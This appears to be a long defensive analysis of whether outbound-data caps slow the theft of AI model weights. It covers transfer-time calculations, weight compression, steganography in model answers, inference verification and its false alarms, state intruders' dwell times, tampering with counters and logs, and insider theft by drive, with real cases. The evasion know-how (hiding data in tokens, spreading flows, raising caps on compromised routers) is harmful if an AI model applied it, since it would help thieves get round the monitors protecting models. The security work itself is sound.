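The cheapest-route argument also affects how much a developer should spend on tightening the cap. In the invented example, the whole benefit comes from raising the attacker's cost for the network route from $5 million to $12 million. Raising it by another $28 million adds no protection until recruiting an employee becomes harder too, because the attacker has already abandoned the network route. Real developers don't know these prices, but a moderate cap combined with better vetting and fewer copies of the weights is likely to be a better use of money than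 a very tight cap alone.

The SL5 draft can justify a much tighter cap because it would also make the physical and human routes harder to use. Even then, tightening the cap adds a security risk, because it pushes more legitimate transfers onto encrypted drives, which a thief could intercept in transit.

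## How long a theft takes under a given limit

How many days a cap adds comes down to one division. The transfer time is the amount of data the thief has to send, divided by the rate at which they can send it:

T = S ÷ (B × u)

S is the size of the file the thief sends, which is smaller than the weights if the thief compresses them first. B is the capped rate, and u is the usable share of that rate. File sizes are usually given in bytes and network speeds in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so a 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits.

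| Capped rate | Usable share | Transfer time for 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | All of it | 160 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | All of it | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | All of it | 18.5 days |
| 10 megabits per second | A tenth | 185 days |

Ten megabits per second is 108 gigabytes a day, close to the daily cap in Rinberg's example. Slowing a fast data-centre connection to that rate would lengthen a theft from minutes to weeks. But the developer can only set B as low as its customers' traffic allows, and the thief has some control over both u and S.

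### What the cap has to let through

Suppose a public service writes a trillion tokens a day. A token is about four characters of English, or about 4 bytes of plain text, so the service sends out 4 terabytes a day, twice the size of the model. That averages 370 megabits per second, 37 times the lowest rate in the table. A thief who took over the whole connection could copy the 2-terabyte model in 12 hours. With a usable share of 10%, the theft would take 5 days, and with 0.5%, it would take 100 days.

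In practice, a cap also has to be higher than average traffic, because traffic varies. If the developer allows 6 terabytes a day and customers use 4, a thief could use the spare 2 terabytes to send out a full copy of the model every day without blocking any customer's answers. One remedy in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* is to let a message out only if it answers one that came in, so the thief has to send in enough requests to account for the extra traffic.

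A trillion tokens a day is no longer a high figure. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's models processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, for customers who connect their own software to them (Rijo 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*). Three quarters earlier, the rate was just over 10 billion a minute (Google, *Q4 earnings call*). The newer figure leaves out Google's own products, but it presumably includes the text that the models read, which doesn't count against an outbound limit. Similarly, The Decoder noted in *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* that an earlier total for all of Google's services mostly reflected computing effort.

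If a tenth of the 46 trillion is output, these customers receive about 18 terabytes of text a day. Under a cap just above that, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take about a day at a usable share of 10%, and three weeks at 0.5%. Those times assume the thief has access to all of this traffic at once. A thief inside one of ten equally busy data centres, each with its own cap, would need ten times as long.

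A system that serves only the developer's staff can run under a much lower cap, although research now uses a lot of tokens too. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, put the company's researchers at around $600 of tokens a day each. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that buys 60 million tokens. A thousand such researchers would use 60 billion a day, or 240 gigabytes as text. If nine tenths of this is model input or work that can stay inside, only 24 gigabytes a day has to leave. A thief who used that entire allowance would need 83 days. The price, the number of researchers and the nine tenths are illustrative, but even large errors in them would not close the gap between 24 gigabytes and 4 terabytes.

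Greenblatt's Redwood Research proposal would keep more of this work inside by having researchers use servers next to the ones that hold the weights. The developer would cap the data leaving each group of servers. Heavy experiments could then run without using up the outer allowance, and a thief would have to get past two caps.

### How much of the traffic a thief can use

Greenblatt expected the usable share to be small. Faking a huge amount of customer traffic for weeks would be hard even for an attacker who had thoroughly hacked the data centre. The attacker might therefore have to hide the data in ordinary-looking answers to real customers, a form of steganography, and those customers would notice if the answers got worse.

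The 10% in the examples above matches an estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which cites methods that hide up to 5 bits in an English word that takes about 40 bits to send. This estimate is probably too high. In their compression tests, Rinberg and colleagues reduced chatbot answers to about 1.4 bits per token, which is roughly the part of the text that a good language model can't predict. Hidden data has to fit into that unpredictable part for the text to look natural. Since 1.4 bits is about 4% of a 4-byte token, the theft from the trillion-token service would take at least 11 days instead of 5.

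The same reasoning weakens the case for compressing answers to tighten the cap. A developer that losslessly compresses its answers to a tenth of their size can cut the cap tenfold, and a thief who seizes the whole connection then needs ten times as long. But this doesn't slow a thief who hides data in the answers. Compression removes only the predictable part of the text, where the thief couldn't have hidden anything, so u rises tenfold as B falls tenfold. Shorter answers would slow this thief, because they leave less text to hide data in.

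The thief must also be able to read the answers that carry the data. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users, of which the thief controls 200,000. If these accounts receive ordinary amounts of text and a tenth of it is stolen data, the thief can use 0.02% of the service's output. For a model of 3.6 terabytes, their estimate of GPT-4's size, the formula gives 6,000 days, or more than 16 years.

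That result depends on the service sending only text. Under the same assumptions, the theft takes 118 days if each user also receives one image a day, 6 days if they also receive half an hour of speech, and under 4 hours if they also receive half an hour of video. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound, so the cap around the weights only has to allow for text. They describe their inputs as order-of-magnitude estimates. They also assume that the thief's chance of being caught each day is the same however much data they send, though a longer transfer gives the defender more days to notice it.

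### Shrinking the file before sending it

Brown and colleagues found in January 2026 that a thief can shrink weights roughly 16- to 100-fold before sending them, if the thief is willing to do repair work afterwards. Shrinking the weights 16-fold cuts the 185-day theft to 11.6 days, and shrinking them 100-fold cuts it to less than 2 days.

Greenblatt foresaw that thieves would compress the weights, and expected this to gain them "some constant factor". Compressing the weights by a factor of 100 would cancel the benefit of lowering a cap from 1 gigabit per second to 10 megabits per second.

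The tests used small models, however. The 16-fold figure comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about a thousandth of outsiders' size estimates for leading models. After repair, it scored 1.6 percentage points lower than the original on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its weights had gone from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, so the compression was closer to 14-fold, and at that rate the theft would take 13 days. A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about tenfold compression, though it also received much less repair work.

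The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker. It comes from a model with 70 billion parameters whose weights stayed close to the originals even at 160-fold, but the team didn't run full evaluations of how well the compressed model worked. Larger models seemed easier to compress in these experiments. If that continues up to the largest models, compression would give the most help to people stealing those models, who are the thieves of greatest concern.

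The 16-fold reduction is measured from two bytes per parameter, but developers often run models at one byte or less. A 2-terabyte file that already stores each parameter in one byte would shrink only eightfold, cutting the time to steal it from 185 days to 23.

Developers can't yet do much to make their weights harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, the cost of compressing it rose by only 3% to 10%. They also tested a method related to Greenblatt's idea of regularly rearranging the weights so that stolen pieces don't fit together. They could easily undo the rearrangement for a single layer of a small model, but recovering the whole model this way looked much harder.

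### Checking answers against their seeds

A developer can also try to reduce the usable share directly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (revised March 2026) proposes doing this with inference verification, in which a trusted server checks that the model produced the answers that were sent out.

The method relies on how language models generate text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second computer should pick the same tokens. If a thief on the model's server changes some tokens to carry hidden data, the answer no longer matches the second computer's.

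The developer logs every prompt and answer together with the seed. A separate, trusted server then checks a random sample of the log. It reads each logged prompt and answer in a single pass and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position, given the text up to that point. It doesn't generate the answers again, because one different token would change everything after it. Reading also takes considerably less compute than generating, and the sample can be small. If 1% of all answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

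An honest server can also produce a mismatch, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the result depends slightly on the order of the steps, which changes with how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide between them. The trusted server therefore estimates how likely an honest server was to produce each token. To avoid a flag, a thief can choose only among tokens likely enough to pass. In the paper's simplified model, about 2% of positions offer a choice between two tokens. Each choice carries one bit, so the thief gets out about one bit per 50 tokens.

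The team tested two Llama models and two Qwen models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, verification kept the usable share of traffic below 0.5%, which makes a theft take more than 200 times as long. In the paper's example, a 1-terabyte model on a service with "1000Gb" of traffic a day takes more than 200 days to steal instead of about one. "Gb" normally means gigabits, but the example is correct only if it means gigabytes here. At 1,000 gigabits (125 gigabytes) a day, the theft would take eight days even without verification.

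The paper counts a token as about 16 bits, not the 32 it takes up as plain text. Half a percent is therefore 0.08 bits per token, or 10 gigabytes a day for the trillion-token service. At that rate, stealing the 2-terabyte model would take 200 days, twice the earlier figure. The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who uses the entire connection without hiding the data. A thief who was already hiding data in a tenth of the text would need 100 to 200 days instead of 5, a slowdown of 20 to 40 times.

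False alarms are a practical problem. The paper gives the rate of wrongly flagged tokens as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. Even at 0.01%, a developer that checked a trillion tokens a day would get 100 million false flags daily. The paper leaves it to the developer to decide how many flags justify an alarm.

The simplest detection rule tested in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) raises an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category, and it flagged nearly all honest traffic. The paper's own rule adds up weak evidence over many answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1% as long as traffic resembles the honest sample used to set it up. In tests, it raised no false alarms and typically caught a poorly informed attacker within 6 to 14 answers, but better-informed attackers could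 leak a few hundredths of a bit per token from some models undetected.

At 0.03 bits per token, the 2-terabyte theft from the trillion-token service would take about 530 days. Stealing a one-kilobyte encryption key would take a fraction of a second. The tests ran for only 250 answers, while a theft at this rate would need hundreds of trillions of tokens. In practice the rule would therefore be applied to far more evidence, but that doesn't help if the leak looks exactly like ordinary rounding noise.

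All of this assumes that the trusted server runs its code correctly and that, although it needs a copy of the weights, it doesn't give the attacker a new way to steal them. The log must record every message exactly as it was sent, and nobody must be able to alter it later. The attacker must not be able to choose the seeds, or to predict or influence which answers the server will check. The scheme also doesn't cover physical theft or side channels, such as signals hidden in the timing of replies.

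These requirements are much stronger than a cap's, since a cap works even if the attacker controls every machine behind it. A state that has taken over the model's servers may well have reached the logging system too. The paper suggests having independent teams run several verification servers, or checking answers against a version of the code from before the intrusion. The paper didn't test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to approve. Some versions approve any sufficiently likely token, which would give a thief more tokens to choose from.

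### When minutes become weeks

The table shows the formula's results for a 2-terabyte model on the trillion-token public service, which emits 4 terabytes a day, and on the illustrative internal system, which emits 24 gigabytes a day. Each cap is assumed to equal the system's traffic, and the usable share is measured against plain text.

| System and size of the file sent | Whole connection usable | 10% usable | 0.5% usable |
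|---|---|---|---|
| Public, full size | 12 hours | 5 days | 100 days |
| Public, 16-fold smaller | 45 minutes | 7.5 hours | 6 days |
| Public, 100-fold smaller | 7 minutes | 72 minutes | 1 day |
| Internal, full size | 83 days | 2.3 years | 46 years |
| Internal, 16-fold smaller | 5 days | 52 days | 2.9 years |
| Internal, 100-fold smaller | 20 hours | 8 days | 167 days |

The usable share can change the estimated time for a theft 200-fold, and the amount of text that has to leave can change it almost as much. Compression has the next largest effect, at 16- to 100-fold. Outsiders estimate that leading models are 1 to 10 terabytes, and this uncertainty about size matters less than the other three factors.

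Stealing the full 2 terabytes takes at least two weeks if the thief can send out no more than 143 gigabytes a day, or 3.6% of the public service's traffic. Verification could keep a thief well below that limit, and even without it, the difficulty of hiding data in text comes close to keeping a thief within the limit. If the thief compresses the file 16-fold, the two-week limit drops to 9 gigabytes a day, or 0.2% of the traffic, slightly less than the 10 gigabytes a day that a thief might still get past verification. With 100-fold compression, it drops to 1.4 gigabytes a day, or 0.04%.

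"Minutes into weeks" therefore fairly describes an internal system that sends out little text, unless the thief can both compress the weights heavily and use much of the connection. For a busy public service, it holds only if the thief stays hidden and can't compress the weights much. Otherwise the cap turns minutes into hours or days, which still gives people time to intervene.

Heavy compression would also undermine very tight caps. Under a cap of 14 gigabytes a day, a 10-terabyte model would take two years to copy at full size, but only 45 days at 16-fold compression and a week at 100-fold. Thiergart and colleagues propose setting caps by the size of the model. To be safe, developers who do this would have to use the smallest size from which a thief could rebuild a useful copy, which is still unknown for the largest models.

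## Whether attackers who stay hidden can wait the limit out

A three-week transfer helps the defender stop a theft only if somebody notices it within those three weeks. State hackers have stayed inside organisations' networks for months, and sometimes years, before anyone found them. Skeptics infer that a cap barely hinders such attackers, because an agency that has already been inside a developer's network for a year can wait another month to copy the file. They assume that an intruder who can hide while doing very little can also hide while sending out terabytes.

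### How long intruders stay hidden

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches, publishes some of the most widely used figures on dwell time, which is how long an intruder has been inside when the victim finds out. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks during 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

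That median covers very different attackers. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment, so they eventually have to announce themselves, and in 44% of ransomware cases the victim first heard of the breach from the gang. The median was 122 days for espionage groups, which try to stay unnoticed, and also for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs, often under false identities. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers a hidden way back into a network, averaged 393 days.

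Across all cases, victims found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, an outside organisation told them 34% of the time, and the attacker told them 14% of the time. Intruders went undetected for a median of about 9 days when victims found them and 25 days when outsiders reported them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). The medians a year earlier were 10 and 26 days (Google Cloud, 2025). Under a cap of 10 megabits per second, a thief who used the whole connection from the first day would finish copying a 2-terabyte model in 18.5 days, about a week before the median outside warning.

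These figures probably understate how long the best intruders stay, because Mandiant can count only the intrusions that somebody discovered. Old intrusions are also hard to date, because organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days, and an investigator who arrives after a year may find no record of how the intruder got in. The undiscovered cases may partly explain why RAND wrote that most skilled long-term intruders last for years, when Mandiant's median for espionage is four months. On the other hand, Mandiant's cases come from more than 16 industries, and a leading AI developer presumably watches its weights more closely than most companies watch even their most important data.

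### What the figures would mean for a theft

A simple calculation shows how much the skeptics' inference depends on copying being as quiet as hiding. Suppose that an intruder runs the same risk of discovery every day, and that defenders find half of all intruders within 122 days. The daily risk is then about 0.6%, and the chance of staying hidden through a transfer that takes T days is:

chance of staying hidden = 2^(−T/122)

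The table compares this with two other scenarios. In the first, intruders go undetected for 393 days on average, as in the BRICKSTORM cases. In the second, the median time to detection is still 122 days for an intruder who does nothing unusual, but copying the weights multiplies the daily risk of detection by ten, which is an invented figure.

| Transfer time | Median of 122 days, copying adds no risk | Average of 393 days, copying adds no risk | Median of 122 days, copying raises the risk tenfold |
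|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 97% | 99% | 75% |
| 20 days | 89% | 95% | 32% |
| 100 days | 57% | 78% | 0.3% |
| 2 years | 2% | 16% | Almost zero |

If copying adds no risk of detection, about nine in ten espionage groups could wait out a delay of weeks, so the skeptics are right about delays that short. They would be wrong about a delay of two years, which would outlast most intruders even then. For transfers that take a few weeks to a few months, the answer depends mainly on how much copying raises the risk of detection. Dwell-time figures can't show this, because they don't separate intruders who were sending out large amounts of data from those who were doing almost nothing.

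### What long-hidden intruders were doing

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, is a prominent example of a patient intruder. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), published by the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA with the National Security Agency and the FBI, reports signs that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, and some were small organisations with limited security.

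During that time the group took very little, mainly databases of user accounts and hashed passwords. It came back for newer versions so that its access would keep working. It probably stole these databases from three servers at one victim over four years, and it stole them twice in nine months at another. Otherwise it explored the network and kept quiet. The agencies concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis, and that its behaviour didn't fit ordinary espionage. The five years are therefore evidence of how long a state can stay hidden when it sends out almost nothing.

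The 2017 data theft from the credit-reporting company Equifax affected far more people but still did not involve much data. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, prosecutors alleged that four members of the Chinese army hacked the company over three months. The four allegedly spent several weeks learning how its databases were organised, ran about 9,000 queries, and took personal data on about 145 million Americans. They allegedly also encrypted their traffic inside the network so that it looked normal, and wiped log files every day. No court has tested these allegations.

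A name, birth date and Social Security number fit into about 100 bytes, so 145 million such records take up roughly 15 gigabytes before compression. A cap of 100 gigabytes a day would have let all of them through in under four hours, whereas finding the data took the thieves several weeks, according to the prosecutors.

Equifax's administrators discovered the intrusion in July 2017, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The GAO's explanation for the delay, as quoted by SecurityWeek, was that Equifax's device for inspecting network traffic was misconfigured and let encrypted traffic through unchecked, because a digital certificate had expired at least ten months before the breach. An administrator found the problem during routine checks. The intruders therefore stayed hidden partly because a monitor wasn't working.

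An older case is less favorable to caps. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) describes a group that the company believed to be a unit of the Chinese army. The group kept its access for an average of 356 days among the 91 victims for which Mandiant could tell when the activity ended. The longest intrusion lasted 1,764 days, or nearly five years. The group wasn't active every day, but in the vast majority of cases it kept stealing data for as long as it had access.

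Some of these thefts were also large. Mandiant had observed the group inside 141 organisations and thought it had probably stolen hundreds of terabytes in total. Even 200 terabytes would average about 1.4 terabytes per victim, which is in the range of outsiders' estimates for the size of a leading model. At least one state group therefore combined long presence with large-scale theft, so proponents of the limits can't say that long-hidden intruders always sit still or take only a few small files.

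### Whether terabytes have left slowly and unseen

The strongest evidence against the proponents' view would be a case in which attackers took terabytes over weeks or months, through a connection that was both capped and monitored, without anyone noticing. None of the cases here meets all of those conditions.

The nearest case is the largest theft Mandiant observed by the same group, which took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from a single organisation over ten months. That averages about 21 gigabytes a day, or 2 megabits per second. At that rate, a thief would need about three months to send a 2-terabyte model, or about six days if the model were first compressed 16-fold. The rate is also close to what a tight cap might allow a thief. The illustrative internal system in the previous section sends out 24 gigabytes a day in total, and half a percent of the public service's traffic is 20 gigabytes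 a day. The skeptics can therefore cite a state group that kept up the necessary rate for most of a year.

However, Mandiant doesn't describe any cap on that victim's connection. On an ordinary corporate network, 2 megabits per second is easy to overlook, and nobody has to account for it. A theft at that rate would use nearly nine tenths of the internal system's daily allowance, and the developer's researchers would find that their own work no longer fit within it. It would be only half a percent of the public service's traffic, so the cap wouldn't make it stand out there, and the developer would have to rely on checks of the answers themselves.

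Mandiant also wrote in 2013 that the network monitoring already in place at victims "rarely records or identifies the data theft". Detection has probably improved since then, but missing the theft itself is worse for defenders than missing only the intruder's presence.

A much larger theft may have taken place in China. Yee's 2026 CNN article *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers* reported a claim that someone had taken more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. The alleged hacker said the extraction took about six months, and nobody seems to have detected it. CNN couldn't verify the claim, though several experts who looked at samples thought they were genuine.

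PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) reports that other researchers were doubtful. NetAskari, the researcher who first drew wide attention to the leak, thought somebody would eventually notice a constant extraction of that size, and that it would most likely have needed inside help. NetAskari's sample came to several gigabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of the claimed total. The samples are decent evidence that someone stole something, but very little evidence of how much.

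If the claim is true, data left Tianjin at an average of about 5 gigabits per second, fast enough to send a 2-terabyte model in under an hour. A connection that can carry this much extra traffic unnoticed does not have a tight cap. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, told Yee that the hacker had avoided attention by spreading the data over many separate systems, so that no single flow looked large. That can defeat an alarm that checks each connection separately, but it doesn't help against a cap on total outbound data.

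The lack of any known case of attackers beating a cap is only weak evidence that caps work. Anthropic still described its outbound limits as experimental in May 2025, so there have been few chances to see one fail. A state that had beaten a cap unnoticed would have no reason to announce it. RAND wrote that the size of frontier models makes theft "easier to monitor or prevent", but it listed this as an assumption and did not test it.

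### What a patient intruder can do besides wait

An intruder with a year to prepare can learn how the defences work and may be able to weaken them before the transfer starts. This is a better argument for the skeptics than the possibility of waiting out the limit.

Part of the preparation is learning what normal activity looks like. CISA reported that Volt Typhoon studies an organisation's security measures, its users' habits and its key technical staff before breaking in, and keeps studying the network afterwards. In some cases the group may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours to avoid setting off alerts. A thief who had watched a developer's outbound traffic for months would have a much better idea of how much extra data could pass as an ordinary busy day. That knowledge moves the thief from the last column of the table towards the first.

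Intruders might also reach the systems meant to detect them. Mandiant found intruders clearing logs and disguising their changes to files, sometimes so thoroughly that victims couldn't prove what had been stolen and had to assume the worst. Kutscher (2026) wrote in *M-Trends 2026* that some espionage groups deliberately establish themselves on routers and remote-access devices because these usually can't run standard security software. Their malware often survives restarts and the usual clean-up. One of these groups targets telecommunications companies, and Help Net Security noted that its activity is generally consistent with that of Salt Typhoon, another state-linked group.

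A router or firewall is also a natural place to enforce an outbound limit. If the limit is a setting on such a device, an intruder who controls the device may be able to raise the limit or falsify the count of data sent. The developer would then lose both the delay and the alarm without knowing it.

Finally, the intruder can wait for the developer to relax the limit. Developers sometimes have to move weights, for example to a new data centre, and they might raise the cap during a product launch or while repairing a fault. If the cap rose from 10 megabits to 1 gigabit per second for a single night, a thief who used the whole connection could send out a 2-terabyte model in 4.4 hours instead of 18.5 days. An intruder would probably get such a chance within two years, but might not within a month.

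An attacker who stays hidden can benefit even if the weights never leave. In his proposal for Redwood Research, Greenblatt pointed out that someone who had taken over the data centre could run the model there, unmonitored. He thought this was probably considerably less bad than losing the weights, though it could still cause huge problems, and he hoped developers could make it hard to continue for long without being noticed. An intruder could also use the developer's computers to train a smaller imitation of the model, which would be quicker to send out. Greenblatt thought the training would be very hard to hide because it would occupy many chips for a while.

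### Counters that the intruder can't log in to

Proponents reply that a patient intruder can only tamper with equipment they can reach. The counters in Greenblatt's proposal have no internet connection, so an intruder couldn't log in to them even with every password on the developer's network. The developer gets a true count as long as one of the counters works properly. If an attacker had a 10% chance of tampering with each of three counters, independently of the others, the chance of corrupting all three would be 0.1%. If all three came from the same compromised factory, the chance could be close to 10%, which is why they would be built from different hardware.

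A cable that is physically too slow to carry the weights quickly also deals with the problem of relaxed limits. It has no setting to change, so someone has to replace equipment on site to raise the limit, which neither a hurried engineer nor an intruder with an administrator's account can do remotely. But the cable has to be fast enough for the busiest hour of the year, and its speed can't be lowered when traffic is light. Greenblatt also suggested using cables that carry data only inwards for some of the traffic, because a data centre might receive far more than it sends, though he didn't know how easy that would be.

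However, a simple counter measures only how much data leaves, not what the data contains. If an intruder hides stolen data inside the permitted traffic, the total looks normal and the counter can't detect the theft. Separate hardware can therefore protect the capped rate, B, but it doesn't reduce the usable share, u. To reduce u, a developer has to inspect the answers, and the server and logs that inference verification needs are much harder to isolate from an intruder than a counter is.

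How much this limitation matters depends on the system. On the internal system, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 83 days to send a 2-terabyte model at full size, so a cap that nobody can tamper with is valuable even without inspection. On the public service, it would take 12 hours. The estimates of 100 days or more for that service all depend on the inspection working too, and a patient intruder has the best chance of interfering with it.

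An intruder might also pass information through the timing of messages, which a device that only counts bytes would miss. According to Redwood Research's proposal, preventing this might require keeping intruders out of the computers that operate the cable, which is much harder than securing one counter. Greenblatt expected that developers could keep such leaks negligible.

There is little evidence on whether the separation would hold against a state. Greenblatt described a design he hadn't tested, and the SL5 standard, which also calls for limits enforced in hardware, is still a draft. The intrusions Mandiant investigated indirectly support keeping monitors separate from the systems they check, because attackers hid on poorly monitored devices and erased logs on machines they had taken over. Mandiant therefore advises organisations to copy their logs to a central store immediately, to set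 off an alarm if the logs stop arriving, and to manage critical systems through a separate channel with its own accounts. But these measures still rely on ordinary networked computers, so their success or failure isn't evidence of how a stand-alone counter would fare.

Equifax's inspection device stopped working because a certificate had expired, not because anyone attacked it. A counter with no network connection avoids that fault, but it can't alert anyone elsewhere, so staff have to read its display and act on what they see. Staff also have to install, repair and replace the counters, which makes them obvious recruitment targets for a state with years to prepare.

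## Insiders, physical media and stolen keys

An outbound limit counts data sent over a cable, so it doesn't affect data carried out on a drive. It also does little against a thief who takes a key instead of the weights, because a key is small enough to fit under any cap. Insiders have an advantage both ways because they already have building passes or accounts on the right machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft and warns that a single compromised employee could steal years of research in minutes.

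### A model on a portable drive

Shops sell portable drives that are smaller than a phone and hold 4 or 8 terabytes. Two of the larger ones would hold a 10-terabyte model, which is at the top of the range outsiders estimate for leading models. At 1 gigabyte per second, copying a 2-terabyte weight file to a drive takes 33 minutes. Sending the same file over the network would take 83 days under the illustrative internal system's cap of 24 gigabytes a day. The cap doesn't slow copying to a drive, however low the developer sets it. If the thief can first compress the weights 16-fold, the file shrinks to 125 gigabytes and fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

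The hard part is getting the weights onto the drive. The thief has to reach a machine that can read the weights, connect the drive to it and leave without anyone noticing. Pulling a storage drive out of a server avoids the copying, but a careful developer encrypts its storage, and a large model is probably spread over many drives. A foreign agency might need months or years to recruit or place someone who can do all this. That preparation is the main delay on this route, and the cap on outbound data does not lengthen it.

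### The drives that the SL5 draft makes routine

The draft SL5 standard caps outbound data so tightly that drives must regularly cross the secure boundary. Thiergart and colleagues require each Weight Enclave to sit in a single facility and forbid direct network connections between enclaves. Any transfer above the outbound limit has to go on encrypted physical media. A developer that opened a second enclave in another city would have to send the model there by courier.

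Training one model across several sites would need far more of these trips. The draft gives a speculative example in which sites exchange their updates to the weights once a day on physical media. A full set of updates can be as large as the model, so a 2-terabyte model could require a 2-terabyte delivery every day, 83 times what the illustrative internal cap allows. Someone who stole one day's updates would not have a working model, because the updates are useful only with the weights they change, but a drive carrying the weights to a new site holds a complete copy.

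Encryption protects that drive as long as the key travels separately and stays secret. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" on these transfers but doesn't specify them. The outbound limit also wouldn't delay a dishonest courier, who could copy the drive, deliver the original on time, and keep the encrypted copy until someone stole the key.

Most of the draft's protection against insiders applies to rooms and people. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter the secure rooms unescorted. Everyone else, including suppliers and staff one tier down, needs a constant escort from the top tier. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Interlocking double doors guard every entrance and exit, and nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Two people, at least one of them a top-tier "custodian", must also approve sensitive operations on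 the weights.

The draft also puts the machines that process the weights in shielded racks, which weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Shielding stops an eavesdropper from reconstructing secrets from those signals, but someone could still carry out a drive. The most direct defence against that is to search people and bags at the exit, which the draft's controls don't include. This may be because the first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, whereas a company could start searching bags within weeks.

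Vetting gets stricter with each tier. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and the company also interviews employees in the top two tiers and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. From the third tier up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs, and from the fourth they must also give notice of travel.

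Thiergart and colleagues doubt this is enough without government help, because a company can use only the records it can lawfully get. They are also unsure how closely a company can monitor its staff under the privacy laws of California, where several leading developers are headquartered. *AI Security Priorities* argues for clearances, or something like them, for AI companies, partly because a clearance investigation considers the whole person, including their vulnerability to foreign intelligence.

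Government clearance does not always prevent insider theft, though. In 2010 the US Army analyst Chelsea Manning, who had a top-secret clearance, copied hundreds of thousands of files onto a rewritable disc and carried it out of a secure room in Iraq.

### What insiders have taken from AI companies

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented insider theft at an AI developer. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but didn't include model weights.

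Ding uploaded more than 14,000 pages in total, The Wire China reported from the trial. At a generous estimate of one megabyte per page, that is about 14 gigabytes, which a cap of 100 gigabytes a day would let through in under three and a half hours. Ding spread the uploads over nearly a year, so no plausible cap would have slowed him.

He also avoided Google's detection software by pasting documents and screenshots into a notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those. A member of Google's security team testified that the pasting removed details the software used to flag confidential files, such as authors' identifiers and folder names. Google was also recording about six million uploads and downloads from company devices every day.

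In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator questioned him on a video call, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, looking for investors for his own company, and had asked an intern to swipe his badge in California. At the end of the month, someone outside Google told it that Ding had presented his company at an event in Beijing. Google cut off his access about an hour later, 19 months after the first upload.

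Investigators took longer to establish how much had been taken. The first indictment, announced in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, covered more than 500 files. The later one, announced in the department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, covered more than 1,000.

Ding does not seem to have been a trained spy. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the seven economic espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding was sentenced to a year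 in prison minus one day, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He has appealed the conviction.

If a disorganised amateur like Ding could go undetected for 19 months, a trained agent presumably could too. But a 2-terabyte model is about 140 times as much data as Ding took, so a developer that accounts for its outbound traffic should be much less likely to miss its theft. The SL5 draft's rules on second jobs and travel would have covered what Ding was doing, but they rely partly on staff reporting honestly, and Ding told Google's investigator that he had no other job.

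In the main case added from 2026, prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of bypassing the network by hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. Staff found the recorder on about 30 September, plugged into the back of a television, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The company's cameras had filmed the engineer on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to enter.

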